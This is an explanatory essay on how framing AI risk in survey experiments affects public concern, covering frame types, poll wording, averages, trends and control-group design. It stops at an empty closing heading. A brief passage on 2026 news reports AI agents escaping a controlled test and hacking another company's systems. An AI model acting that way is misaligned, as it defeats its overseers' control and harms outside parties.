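# Framing AI risk: which messages raise public concern, and whether extinction can be made salient

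## Frames, concern and salience

AI could harm people in many ways, and anyone who wants to warn the public has to choose which harms to talk about, such as lost jobs, AI in warfare, children confiding in chatbots, or human extinction. Social scientists call this choice a frame, a way of presenting an issue that emphasizes one aspect of it. They test frames with survey experiments, randomly assigning respondents to different texts and comparing their answers. They want to learn which frame makes people more worried about AI, and whether the extra worry changes anything else, such as the policies people support or how they vote.

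### Where the question came from

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The preamble to CAIS's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short text with many signatories might make it easier. CAIS director Dan Hendrycks told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", according to Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*.

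Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, had already raised this objection two weeks before the statement, when they responded to Hinton's warnings by calling such visions science fiction and asking for attention to the harm AI already does. The editors of Nature took the same side a few weeks after the statement. They argued that "doomsday talk" does damage by spurring nations to race for the technology, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They said it also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

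In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) answered the editors that, in risk management, the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone may ignore it. By that rule, those who want to set extinction aside carry the heavier burden of proof, and Price thinks the editors fell far short of meeting it. He also saw no need to choose between near and distant risks, and Brauner and Chan (2023) took the same view in a TIME article, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*.

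People on both sides of the debate over extinction risk make claims about the public that survey experiments can test, though no survey can settle how likely extinction is. One such claim is that talk of extinction draws worry away from AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 participants, which found no consistent evidence for this claim.

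Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, advise campaigners against leading with extinction, although they take the risk seriously and want policies to address it. They argue that reminders of death make people defensive, that people underestimate exponential growth and so fail to see how fast AI could improve, and that nobody has lived through anything like an AI takeover. They suggest talking about jobs and children instead.

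These reasons come from general psychology and need to be tested on messages about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge a possible counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which moved public opinion on nuclear war. They reply that viewers in 1983 knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. That may well be true, but the film reminded viewers of death as forcefully as any message about AI could. Their reply therefore defends the argument from experience but leaves the film as evidence against the argument from mortality.

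### Two kinds of framing

Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, found that scholars use the word "frame" for two things. A frame in communication is the words, images and style that a speaker chooses, while a frame in thought is what a person considers relevant. A framing effect occurs when a frame in communication changes a frame in thought. Druckman also divided framing effects into two types, and this distinction is important for reading studies of AI risk.

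Equivalence framing states the same facts in different words. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) is the classic demonstration. It asked 152 students to imagine a disease that threatens to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes against it. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose the first programme. Another 155 students got the same story, but with the programmes described in deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. In this group, 78 percent chose the second programme.

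Saving 200 out of 600 is the same thing as letting 400 die, so both groups faced the same pair of programmes. Support for the certain option nevertheless fell from 72 to 22 percent. Tversky and Kahneman explain this by supposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and that each further life counts for a little less than the one before. Write v(x) for the value a person puts on saving x lives. Because v flattens out as x grows, v(200) is more than a third of v(600), and the certain rescue looks better than the gamble. Losses flatten out too. The pain of 400 deaths is more than two-thirds of the pain of 600, so in the second version the gamble looks better. (The full theory adds a rule for how people weight probabilities, which pushes in the same direction.)

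Emphasis framing highlights a different aspect of the issue. In Druckman's example, people may think differently about a Ku Klux Klan rally depending on whether a speaker presents it as a matter of free speech or of public safety. These are separate considerations, and a sensible person could give weight to both. In *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, Brugman (2025) reports that about nine in ten frames in political framing experiments are emphasis frames.

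Nearly all studies of AI risk use emphasis frames, which draw attention to different aspects of an issue. Researchers usually compare a text about unemployment with a text about extinction. An equivalence test would instead compare two wordings of the same claim, such as "a 5 percent chance that AI kills everyone" and "a 95 percent chance that it does not". The unemployment and extinction texts make different claims, and a reader can believe one and reject the other. If the unemployment text raises concern more, researchers learn at best which risk moves people, not which wording does. That is of little use to someone who wants to talk about extinction more effectively.

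If campaigners switch from extinction to jobs because messages about jobs raise more concern, they are raising concern about a different problem, and the support they win may go to retraining schemes rather than limits on the most powerful systems. Trippenbach and colleagues, however, expect worry about everyday harms to create demand for structural measures that also reduce the other risks. They may be right, but greater concern among people who read about jobs is not evidence of that demand. Researchers would have to ask those people about the measures.

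The distinction between equivalence frames and emphasis frames is not perfectly sharp. Brugman cites a point by the psychologists Sher and McKenzie that logically equivalent statements can convey different information. A politician who mentions the two-thirds of voters in favour of a policy, and not the third against, hints at his own position. Likewise, someone who speaks of a 5 percent chance of extinction is plainly giving a warning, and listeners may respond to the warning as much as to the number. Some scholars want to stop studying emphasis frames because their effects are hard to distinguish from those of simply drawing attention to a topic. This is a fair theoretical objection, but it matters less to someone choosing a message, since campaigners don't confine themselves to logically equivalent statements.

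### What a survey can measure

A respondent called Joan might think AI could one day wipe out humanity, and say this worries her if a pollster asks. But she might never think about it otherwise, and vote based on prices. Whether she counts as "concerned about AI" depends on which question the pollster asks.

| Outcome | A typical question | Joan's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived likelihood | How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction? | It is possible |
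| Concern about a named risk | How worried are you that AI will cause human extinction? | Worried |
| General concern | How worried are you about AI overall? | Somewhat worried |
| Salience | What are the most important problems facing the country? | Prices; AI does not occur to her |
| Policy support | Do you favour or oppose strict limits on powerful AI systems? | In favour |
| Voting intention | Which candidate will you vote for? | The one she trusts on prices |
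| Action | Will you sign this petition now? | Not today |

A campaign could truthfully report that Joan fears extinction and backs regulation, but a politician would still be right to conclude that no one will lose an election because of her.

Researchers themselves have mixed up these outcomes. In their first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various harms. They came to suspect that this item blended an event's likelihood with its gravity, and in later experiments they asked separately about AI's capability, the likelihood of each outcome within ten years, and its impact if it occurred. Respondents rated existential risks (extinction, and also a permanent loss of human control or potential) as clearly less likely than immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, but roughly equal to them in impact. People who answer this way already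 accept that extinction would be terrible but doubt that it will happen, so a message that dwells on its severity doesn't address their doubt.

Concern about a named risk and general concern are more closely related. Clearer Thinking, which runs psychological studies online, asked people about 16 AI-related worries, from job losses to plagiarism, each on a scale from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). A factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying quantities behind many answers, found one strongly dominant factor. People who worry about one thing AI might do tend to worry about the rest, so it makes sense to speak of an overall level of concern. But this finding is about differences between people, so it doesn't show whether a message that raises one worry in a given person will also raise the other 15. The researchers asked about general concern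 again at the end of the questionnaire, in case the long list of dangers had made people more worried.

Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind unprompted and how high people rank it among other problems. Readers often confuse it with concern. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60 percent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Yet in a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. These results are consistent, because a person can be concerned about AI and still rank other problems higher. The ranking matters politically because elites and institutions largely decide the issues that the public ranks low, as Trippenbach and colleagues argue from public policy research.

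Salience is also hard to study by experiment. Anyone who has just read three paragraphs about AI has AI in mind, whatever the paragraphs said, so a respondent who names it as a major problem two minutes later may not do so the following week.

Support, voting intention and action are each a step further removed from concern. Hoes and Gilardi measured support for a petition on responsible AI separately from signing it, because many people support a petition without signing it. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) write that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do. The vast majority of the roughly 1,800 survey questions on AI in their database are about what people think, so there is little evidence on behaviour.

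### Random assignment and the treatment effect

If a poll finds that people who have read about extinction from AI are more worried than people who have not, the reading may have worried them, but it is equally possible that worried people seek out such reading. Random assignment rules out the second explanation. A computer randomly assigns each respondent either to read the message or to join a control group, which reads nothing or something unrelated. The groups are then alike on average in age, politics, prior worry and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. If their answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the message caused the difference.

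The treatment effect is the average answer among those who saw the message minus the average in the control group. If the first group averages 6.4 on a ten-point scale of worry and the second 6.1, the effect is 0.3. This average doesn't show how the change was distributed. Everyone may have moved by 0.3 points, or one person in ten may have moved by three points while the rest didn't move at all.

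A before-and-after survey supports much weaker conclusions than a controlled experiment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, asking about the risk and its priority before and after the talk. Such a comparison can show that answers changed over the evening. But without a control group, it cannot separate the effect of the speaker's arguments from the effect of answering the same questions twice or of wanting to be agreeable. People who attend a talk on existential risk are also an unusual sample of the public.

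*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports a March 2020 experiment in which 1,936 American adults read a short definition of AI. A control group of 469 read nothing further about its promise or dangers. A second group also read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, a third that it would disrupt lives and could bring about the end of humanity, and a fourth read both statements. All then rated their support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4. Support averaged 2.59 among those who read only the hopeful statement and 2.41 among those who read only the dark one. The difference was statistically significant but small, about a sixth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers spread).

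The control group averaged 2.50, almost exactly halfway between those two numbers, and neither message differed significantly from it. So the experiment gives no good evidence that mentioning the end of humanity lowered support for AI, although the two numbers alone might suggest that it did. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may have been too weak to have an effect. The experiment also measured support for AI, which is different from fear of extinction. A campaigner can choose between two drafts by comparing them with each other, but needs a control group to judge whether either one raises concern.

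## How many people fear extinction from AI, and how to read the figure

In September 2026 Quinnipiac University asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned, which add up to the 73 percent in the poll's headline. Two years earlier, Elsey and Moss asked British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, and estimated that 9 percent of the British public would list AI (*British public perception of existential risks*, 2024).

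The two polls come from different countries and years, but much of the gap comes from the difference in their questions. This matters when choosing a message because its effect depends on the baseline, the level of concern people report before seeing it. A message cannot add much if three-quarters of people already say they are concerned, but it has a lot of room to bring AI to mind if only one in eleven thinks of it unprompted.

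### Unprompted and prompted answers

Elsey and Moss, of the nonprofit research organisation Rethink Priorities, put their question to 1,452 people from an online panel in the summer of 2024 and weighted the answers to match the British adult population. Respondents had three blank spaces for their answers and no list to choose from. Climate change came first at 58 percent, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42 percent, pandemics at 37 percent, and asteroids and other cosmic events at 25 percent. When the Existential Risk Observatory asked a similar open question earlier, 7 percent of American and 11 percent of Dutch respondents named AI.

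When the polling company YouGov gave Britons a list of possible causes of extinction in 2023 and let them pick up to three, about 17 percent picked AI. That was nearly twice the share who named it in Elsey and Moss's survey, which asked for causes without giving a list. YouGov's respondents picked about two causes each, whereas most of Elsey and Moss's filled all three spaces. The open question therefore gave higher figures for other dangers. For example, 58 percent named climate change, compared with 38 percent who picked it from YouGov's list. AI had a lower figure without a list, which suggests that its presence on the list made a difference.

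Elsey and Moss offer two explanations. People may not think of extinction by AI on their own but find it plausible once a pollster mentions it, or they may think of it but not say so for fear of looking silly. Their survey cannot distinguish between the two. Campaigners would need to tell the first group about the risk, but the second group may need to see that respectable people share their view, which was part of the purpose of the CAIS statement.

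Even the 9 percent figure does not measure how many people fear extinction from AI. The question assumed extinction and asked for three likely causes, so someone who thought the idea absurd could still have named AI, while someone who ranked AI fourth would not be counted.

In April 2023 Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults how much they worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI on themselves and on society. It estimates that 72 percent of the population worried only a little or not at all, and that fewer than 10 percent worried a lot. The question covered every kind of harm, so daily worry about extinction was presumably even rarer. Yet in a YouGov poll shortly before, 46 percent of Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race.

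Researchers at Rethink note that people who say they are "concerned" may mean that the outcome is likely, that it would be dreadful, or that thinking about it makes them anxious. Almost anyone can be concerned about the end of humanity in the second sense, if only while answering the question. The 72 percent figure also predates even the CAIS statement, so Americans may worry more today.

Polls that ask about AI's effects on "society" or "humanity" also tend to produce higher figures than polls that ask about the respondent's own life. *Study Report*, by Travis M., gives further results from the October 2025 Clearer Thinking study of 16 AI worries. Of its 403 American participants, 55 percent were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, but only 35 percent were highly concerned about its effects on their own lives. Individually, 43 percent were more concerned for society than for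 themselves, while only 2.4 percent were more concerned for themselves.

Rankings produce the lowest figures, since people have to place other issues below AI to put it near the top. The Seismic Foundation's five-country survey used a ranking, and AI came below war and unemployment. Dupont (2023), writing for the polling firm Public First, asked British adults to choose from a list the three issues on which politicians should do more. Four percent chose regulating new technologies such as AI, against 50 percent for hospital waiting lists and 44 percent for energy bills. Dupont thinks this is too demanding a test, because other abstract issues, such as speeding up science and tackling racism, scored about as low.

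People can rate AI as a serious fear when they don't have to choose between dangers. In Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, carried out in April 2026, respondents rated how afraid they were of each danger. According to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek report on the survey, 51.9 percent were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process. This fear ranked third, behind corrupt officials and a new world war. Chapman had never before included questions specifically about AI, so AI's first appearance in the top ten, reported in the Greek headline, doesn't show that fear of it has risen.

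### Where the pollster draws the line

When a poll asks directly about extinction, the headline figure depends heavily on which answers the pollster or journalist adds together. In mid-September 2026, Public First asked 2,064 American adults, in a poll for Politico, how great a risk there was that advanced AI would destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent thought it almost certain, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. The majority in the headline is the sum of these three groups, 63 percent. Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество* reports that another 15 percent saw a very small risk, 7 percent saw none and 15 percent could not say.

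Without the "moderate" group, the 63 percent falls to 37. Quinnipiac's 73 percent falls to 38 when counting only the "very concerned". In an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 33 percent of Americans said there was a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The three questions differ, so these figures don't measure the same thing. Still, the strongest answers range only from 33 to 38 percent, while the headline figures range from 33 to 73. Roughly a third of Americans take the danger very seriously, and another quarter to a third take it somewhat seriously.

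A campaigner can say that fear of extinction from AI is common in America, but not that it is what Americans fear most about AI. In the October poll, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems and 65 percent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. Quinnipiac asked whether respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so, and 52 percent chose people while 33 percent chose AI agents.

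### One sentence, five samples

Pollsters have also asked people whether they agree with the CAIS statement, and the results vary widely even though the wording is the same. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a survey of a book-talk audience at Harvard, cites two of these polls. YouGov, working for the AI Policy Institute, found that 70 percent of American voters agreed, while the Harvard Undergraduate Association found that about 40 percent of Harvard students did. Polls by Rethink Priorities and Public First fell in between, and agreement among the book-talk audience was far higher than in any of these polls.

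| Survey | Respondents | Date | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | 1,001 US voters | July 2023 | 70% |
| Rethink Priorities | US adults | 2023 | 59% |
| Public First | About 2,000 UK adults | August–September 2023 | 48% |
| Harvard Undergraduate Association | 273 Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | About 40% |
| Harvard book talk, before the event | 89 members of the audience | March 2026 | 93% |

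Chance cannot explain a spread this wide. Even if the 273 students were a random sample of Harvard undergraduates, which is doubtful, sampling error would move their figure by only about six points either way. Differences between the groups surveyed matter more. Voters differ from adults as a whole, and Harvard undergraduates differ from both. The book-talk audience had chosen to attend an event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* suggests that their high agreement may also reflect the progress of AI since 2023. That is possible, but such an audience would probably have agreed in any year.

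The answer scale matters as much as the sample. In Rethink's American survey, 59 percent agreed with the statement, 26 percent disagreed, and 15 percent took neither side or didn't know. In Public First's British survey, 48 percent agreed, 12 percent disagreed, and 40 percent were in the middle. Agreement was 11 points lower among the British, but among people who took a side it was higher, at 80 percent (48 out of 60) compared with 69 percent of the Americans (59 out of 85). This doesn't show that the British are more supportive, since many of those in the middle may lean against the statement, but the 48 percent figure doesn't show that they are more sceptical either.

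Questionnaires can also differ in the questions that come before the statement. Ten questions about killer robots would probably raise agreement, and ten about medical research might lower it. A fair comparison of two countries would use the same questionnaire in both, with the same statement, answer options and question order.

Finally, agreement is an imperfect sign of fear. A respondent may agree with the statement because they want governments to work on preventing extinction, even though they think it very unlikely, as many people feel about asteroids. Another may be more afraid of AI but disagree because they reject the comparison with nuclear war.

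### Why some people disagree

Campaigners tend to explain a low figure in the way that suits them. Those who favour messages about everyday harms say that people don't believe in extinction, while those who favour extinction messages say that people haven't yet heard the argument. People may also think the danger is distant or have more pressing concerns, or the answer scale may have led them towards a low answer.

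Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* provides the best evidence on this. Rethink Priorities asked a new sample of Americans whether they agreed with the statement and why. This time 31.2 percent, roughly 330 people, disagreed. Their written reasons were sorted into themes, and one comment could fall under several.

| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
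| Other priorities matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will keep control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

"Other priorities" was the most common theme by a wide margin, though the statement's wording may have encouraged this by setting AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Many respondents objected to that comparison. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." Someone who thinks this could still be quite worried about AI and favour strict rules. Other respondents brought up problems that the statement doesn't mention, especially climate change, so the comparison can't explain the whole theme.

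About a fifth of the comments mentioned that the risk was distant in time. Since 7.9 percent mentioned both timing and other priorities, about half of those who disagreed gave at least one of these two reasons. People can give either reason without denying that AI could ever cause extinction. The Rethink researchers were struck by how many people saw no need to worry now because AI cannot currently cause extinction. One respondent said that Siri could not even take down text messages reliably. Objections like this were based on the technology of 2023, and some of the people who made them may have changed their minds since.

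Rethink's poll of April 2023 also suggests that timing matters. It estimates that 9 percent of American adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22 percent within 50 years. YouGov, which set no time limit, had just found that 44 percent thought it very or somewhat likely, but its answer options were different, so only Rethink's two figures are cleanly comparable. Respondents in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments rated existential risks as less likely than immediate harms, but they were judging a period of ten years. Some of their apparent disbelief may have reflected a view that these risks were further off.

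At most 13 percent of the whole sample expressed outright disbelief in extinction from AI. This counts everyone who rejected extinction, said that humans would stay in control, said that AI lacked the ability or a physical body, or called the idea science fiction. They make up at most 41 percent of those who disagreed, and fewer if anyone gave two of these reasons. Those who simply rejected extinction make up 7 percent of the whole sample. These numbers probably understate disbelief in the population. The researchers did not code the comments of people who agreed, some of whom may have wanted a precaution against something they thought very unlikely, and those who disagreed wrote down whichever reason came to mind.

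Dupont found signs of unfamiliarity in Britain, though it doesn't appear among the themes. He asked people who had rated the danger of advanced AI below 5 out of 10 to explain why. Most often, they said they weren't sure or that it was a gut feeling. Only about 20 percent said that such AI was impossible or very far off, and fewer than 1 percent said that it would be good by default. Many assumed that someone could simply switch it off. Explaining why this might be hard could change their minds, but that is an untested guess.

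Campaigners who discount the low figures as uninformed ought to discount the high ones too, because a person who has never thought about AI and extinction may agree with the statement as casually as another rejects it. When Dupont's respondents explained why human-level AI would be dangerous, several mentioned only the *Terminator* films.

People's stated reasons cannot reveal the effect of the answer scale, because respondents don't know how they would have answered on a different one. Dupont's comparison of two polls, however, suggests that the scale matters. When respondents were asked to tick every technology they thought likely within 30 years, 43 percent ticked a computer program as intelligent as a human. In a separate poll that asked about this development directly, 72 percent said it was likely. People tend to tick a few items rather than go through the whole list, so a low share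 on a tick-box question may mean only that they stopped early.

### Averages of probability estimates

In some surveys, people give a numerical probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Their answers cluster near zero, with a long tail towards 100%. The mean, median and mode therefore differ, which makes the results easy to misquote.

Suppose nine people answer 1, 1, 1, 5, 15, 20, 30, 50 and 90 percent. The most common answer is 1 percent. The median, the middle answer when all nine are put in order, is 15 percent. The mean, the sum divided by nine, is about 24 percent. So from the same answers, one campaigner could report that the public puts the risk at 24 percent and another that the most common estimate is 1 percent.

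Real surveys show the same pattern. Rethink Priorities asked Americans this question in an earlier survey, and according to Elsey and Moss the median answer was around 15 percent, while the most common was about 1 percent. The median implies that half the respondents said about 15 percent or more, so the most common answer was not the majority view. Experts' answers are skewed as well. In a 2023 survey that the Harvard study uses for comparison, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, and their median was 5 percent and their mean 16.2 percent.

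The median is a better guide to a typical person's answer because a few extreme answers hardly affect it. Every answer affects the mean, including those of people who typed 100 as a protest or 50 because they had no idea. This matters in experiments, which usually measure a treatment's effect as a difference between means. If a message raised the answer of the person in the example from 50 to 95 percent and didn't change the other eight answers, the mean would rise by five percentage points and the median would stay the same. Researchers who ask for probabilities should therefore report both, and preferably the share of people above some threshold, such as 10 percent.

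These averages don't measure how firmly people hold their estimates. A person who has just made up a figure of 15 percent may not act as if there were a 15 percent chance of everyone dying. Few people would board an aeroplane with a 15 percent chance of crashing, yet in 2023 most Americans hardly worried about AI from day to day.

### The trend since 2023

Only repeated questions can show a trend, and the longest American series is not about extinction. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) gives these shares for "more concerned", with independents counted under the party they lean towards:

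| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% |

Concern rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and the overall level has barely changed since. But Democrats have replaced Republicans as the more concerned party. From 2023 to 2026, concern rose from 45 to 63 percent among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties hardly changed.

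Fear of extinction has divided along similar lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent. Other polls from the autumn of 2026 found a gap in the same direction. In Politico's poll, 70 percent of Kamala Harris's voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60 percent of Donald Trump's. In the October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. That gap is wider, as may often happen when a pollster counts only the strongest answer.

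This makes a finding from October 2025 look dated. Travis M. found no link between political views and overall concern about AI, and concluded that the issue had not yet been politicised. His sample was small, but the result fits Pew's for that year, when 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited. His result seems to come from a time when the two parties' levels of concern were crossing. The baseline for a message tested now will probably differ by party, and a result from 2025 may not hold for both.

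Reuters and Ipsos ask the most useful repeated question on extinction for the whole electorate. In their poll that ended on 5 October 2026, 62 percent of registered voters said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports roughly the same share in August 2025. On this measure, voters were no more fearful after a year of rapid AI progress and bad news.

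Comparing answers to different questions would suggest a much more dramatic change. In 2023 YouGov found 46 percent concerned about the end of the human race, and in 2026 Quinnipiac found 73 percent concerned about human survival, an apparent rise of 27 points in three and a half years. But AI that "could potentially threaten" survival is a weaker prospect than AI ending humanity, and in YouGov's own 2026 figures neither liberals nor conservatives come near 73 percent. Questions can also differ within a single series. In June 2026 Reuters and Ipsos found that 53 percent of Americans worried about AI costing someone in their household a job, according to Europe Sun's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption*. In October 84 percent of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers. The second question is about the country rather than the respondent's household, and it would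 have produced a higher number in June as well.

### Did the events of 2026 raise concern?

There was a series of alarming news stories about AI in the summer and autumn of 2026. OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test in July and hacked into another company's systems. In September a researcher at Anthropic, another leading AI company, publicly resigned over the possibility that AI would wipe out humanity, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that happening within a decade above 10 percent. The heads of both companies then called for slower development. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters report, 69 percent of Americans had followed the news of these calls.

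In the same September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39 percent said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 percent in August and the highest share since pollsters first asked the question in March. But the rise could be chance. The September poll had a margin of error of three points, and if August's was similar, the margin on the difference is about four points.

Answers to two other poll questions changed little from before the events to after them. Reuters/Ipsos asked about the future of humankind, and Quinnipiac asked whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53 percent expected more harm, little changed from March. These results are evidence against a large, lasting rise in general concern. They don't rule out a smaller rise, or a rise among some people hidden by a fall among others, as happened in Pew's figures.

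Democrats had already become the more worried party when Pew did its 2026 fieldwork in June, before the agents' break-in and the September warnings, so those events cannot have caused the reversal. They may have widened the gap afterwards, but so may other things that happened in the same few months. Trump called the warnings a hoax, which gave his supporters a reason to doubt them and his opponents a reason to believe them. There was also a midterm election campaign, and people in many towns were fighting the construction of data centres. A poll taken at the end of that period cannot show how much each contributed.

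To isolate the effect of one event, a pollster would need to ask the same people the same question shortly before and after it. Because pollsters can't know in advance when an event like a break-in by rogue AI agents will happen, the best opportunity is a survey that is already under way when the news comes out. Researchers can then compare people who answered the day before with those who answered the day after. Even then, the two groups may differ, because people who reply early to a survey are not quite like those who reply late.

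Campaigners face the same difficulty in evaluating their own work. If they launched an extinction message in early September 2026 and found more concern at the end of the month, they could not attribute the increase to their message without a control group exposed to the same news.

### How to check a new figure

In November 2026, the Russian newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda reported that most Russians considered the threat of losing control over AI to be real (*Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ*, 2026). This poll can serve as practice for reading the next figure, which will be published soon.

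1. Find the exact question. The pollsters asked whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Losing control is not the same as extinction, and a person can think a fear justified without feeling it.
2. Break the total into its parts. The newspaper gives "more than 60 percent", but 18 percent said definitely justified and 41 percent rather justified, which makes 59. Most of that majority chose the milder answer.
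3. Look at what else people could say. Thirty-one percent called the fears exaggerated and 10 percent couldn't answer. The scale had no middle option, so people with a weak opinion had to pick a side or give up.
4. Check who answered, and when. The sample was 1,800 adults, surveyed online from 3 to 6 November. Agreement ran from 49 percent among those under 30 to 68 percent among those over 60, so a sample with too many young people would have produced a lower total.
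5. For a claim about change, insist on an earlier answer to the same question from the same kind of sample. A single poll cannot show that Russians are growing more afraid.
6. If the figure is a probability, ask whether it is a mean, a median or the most common answer, and what period it covers.
7. Write down the most the figure supports. Here it is that a majority of Russian adults, when asked, lean towards thinking that worry about losing control of AI is reasonable. How many of them would have brought it up themselves is a separate question, and in Britain in 2024 the answer for extinction was about one in eleven.

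## How to test a frame and read the effect

Suppose a campaigner has written a page about extinction from AI and wants to know whether it makes readers more concerned. Random assignment gives her a fair comparison, but she still has to decide what the control group reads, what to ask and how many people to recruit. Poor choices can make the page seem to work when it doesn't, or hide a real effect.

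### What the control group reads

The simplest control group reads nothing. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults. People in the message groups had to keep a short text about AI on screen for at least 30 seconds, while the control group went straight to the questions. Any difference between them therefore combines the effect of what the text said with the effect of having just thought about AI. This comparison is enough for a campaigner choosing between publishing her page and staying silent, but it doesn't show whether the extinction frame itself caused the difference.

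Giving the control group an unrelated text helps isolate the effect of the frame. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two experiments, on science funding and satellite security, that tested an interactive AI tool designed to make distant risks feel close. The control groups used the same tool to imagine meeting a celebrity or having sounds turn into colours, so novelty alone could not explain a difference between the groups.

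Researchers can also test one element of a message by removing it for the control group. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment in which three groups read that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, while a control group got no date. This comparison measures what a date adds to a warning about jobs, but not the effect of the warning itself. The meaning of "no effect compared with the control group" therefore depends on what the control group saw, which a reader has to find out.

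### Matching the texts

Two texts with different frames usually differ in other ways too. If the extinction text is twice as long as the jobs text and quotes a Nobel laureate, any difference in readers' concern could come from the frame, the length or the quotation.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. They wrote two versions of the same articles, keeping the facts and length nearly the same. One version said that nobody understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them.

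Frames about different dangers can't be matched so closely, because the danger has to change, but a researcher can hold the length, tone, reading level and source constant. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study led by Tabi Ward that compared stories about one victim with statistics about many. Her team wrote both versions for each of several risks, so the risk was the same within every pair. Comparisons between the risks are harder to interpret, because one story was hypothetical and the others came from news reports.

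Even well-matched texts can differ in how well they are written. A study with one text per frame can't separate the effect of the frame from the effect of the particular text, so a good frame can look weak because its one paragraph was clumsy. If texts with the same frame vary in their effects by about 0.1 standard deviations, a study with one text for extinction and one for jobs will typically show a gap of about 0.14 (0.1 × √2) from this variation alone, even with a million respondents. With four texts per frame, the gap falls to 0.07. The campaigner can do this without recruiting more people by dividing 200 readers among four extinction texts and averaging the results.

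### What to ask, and when

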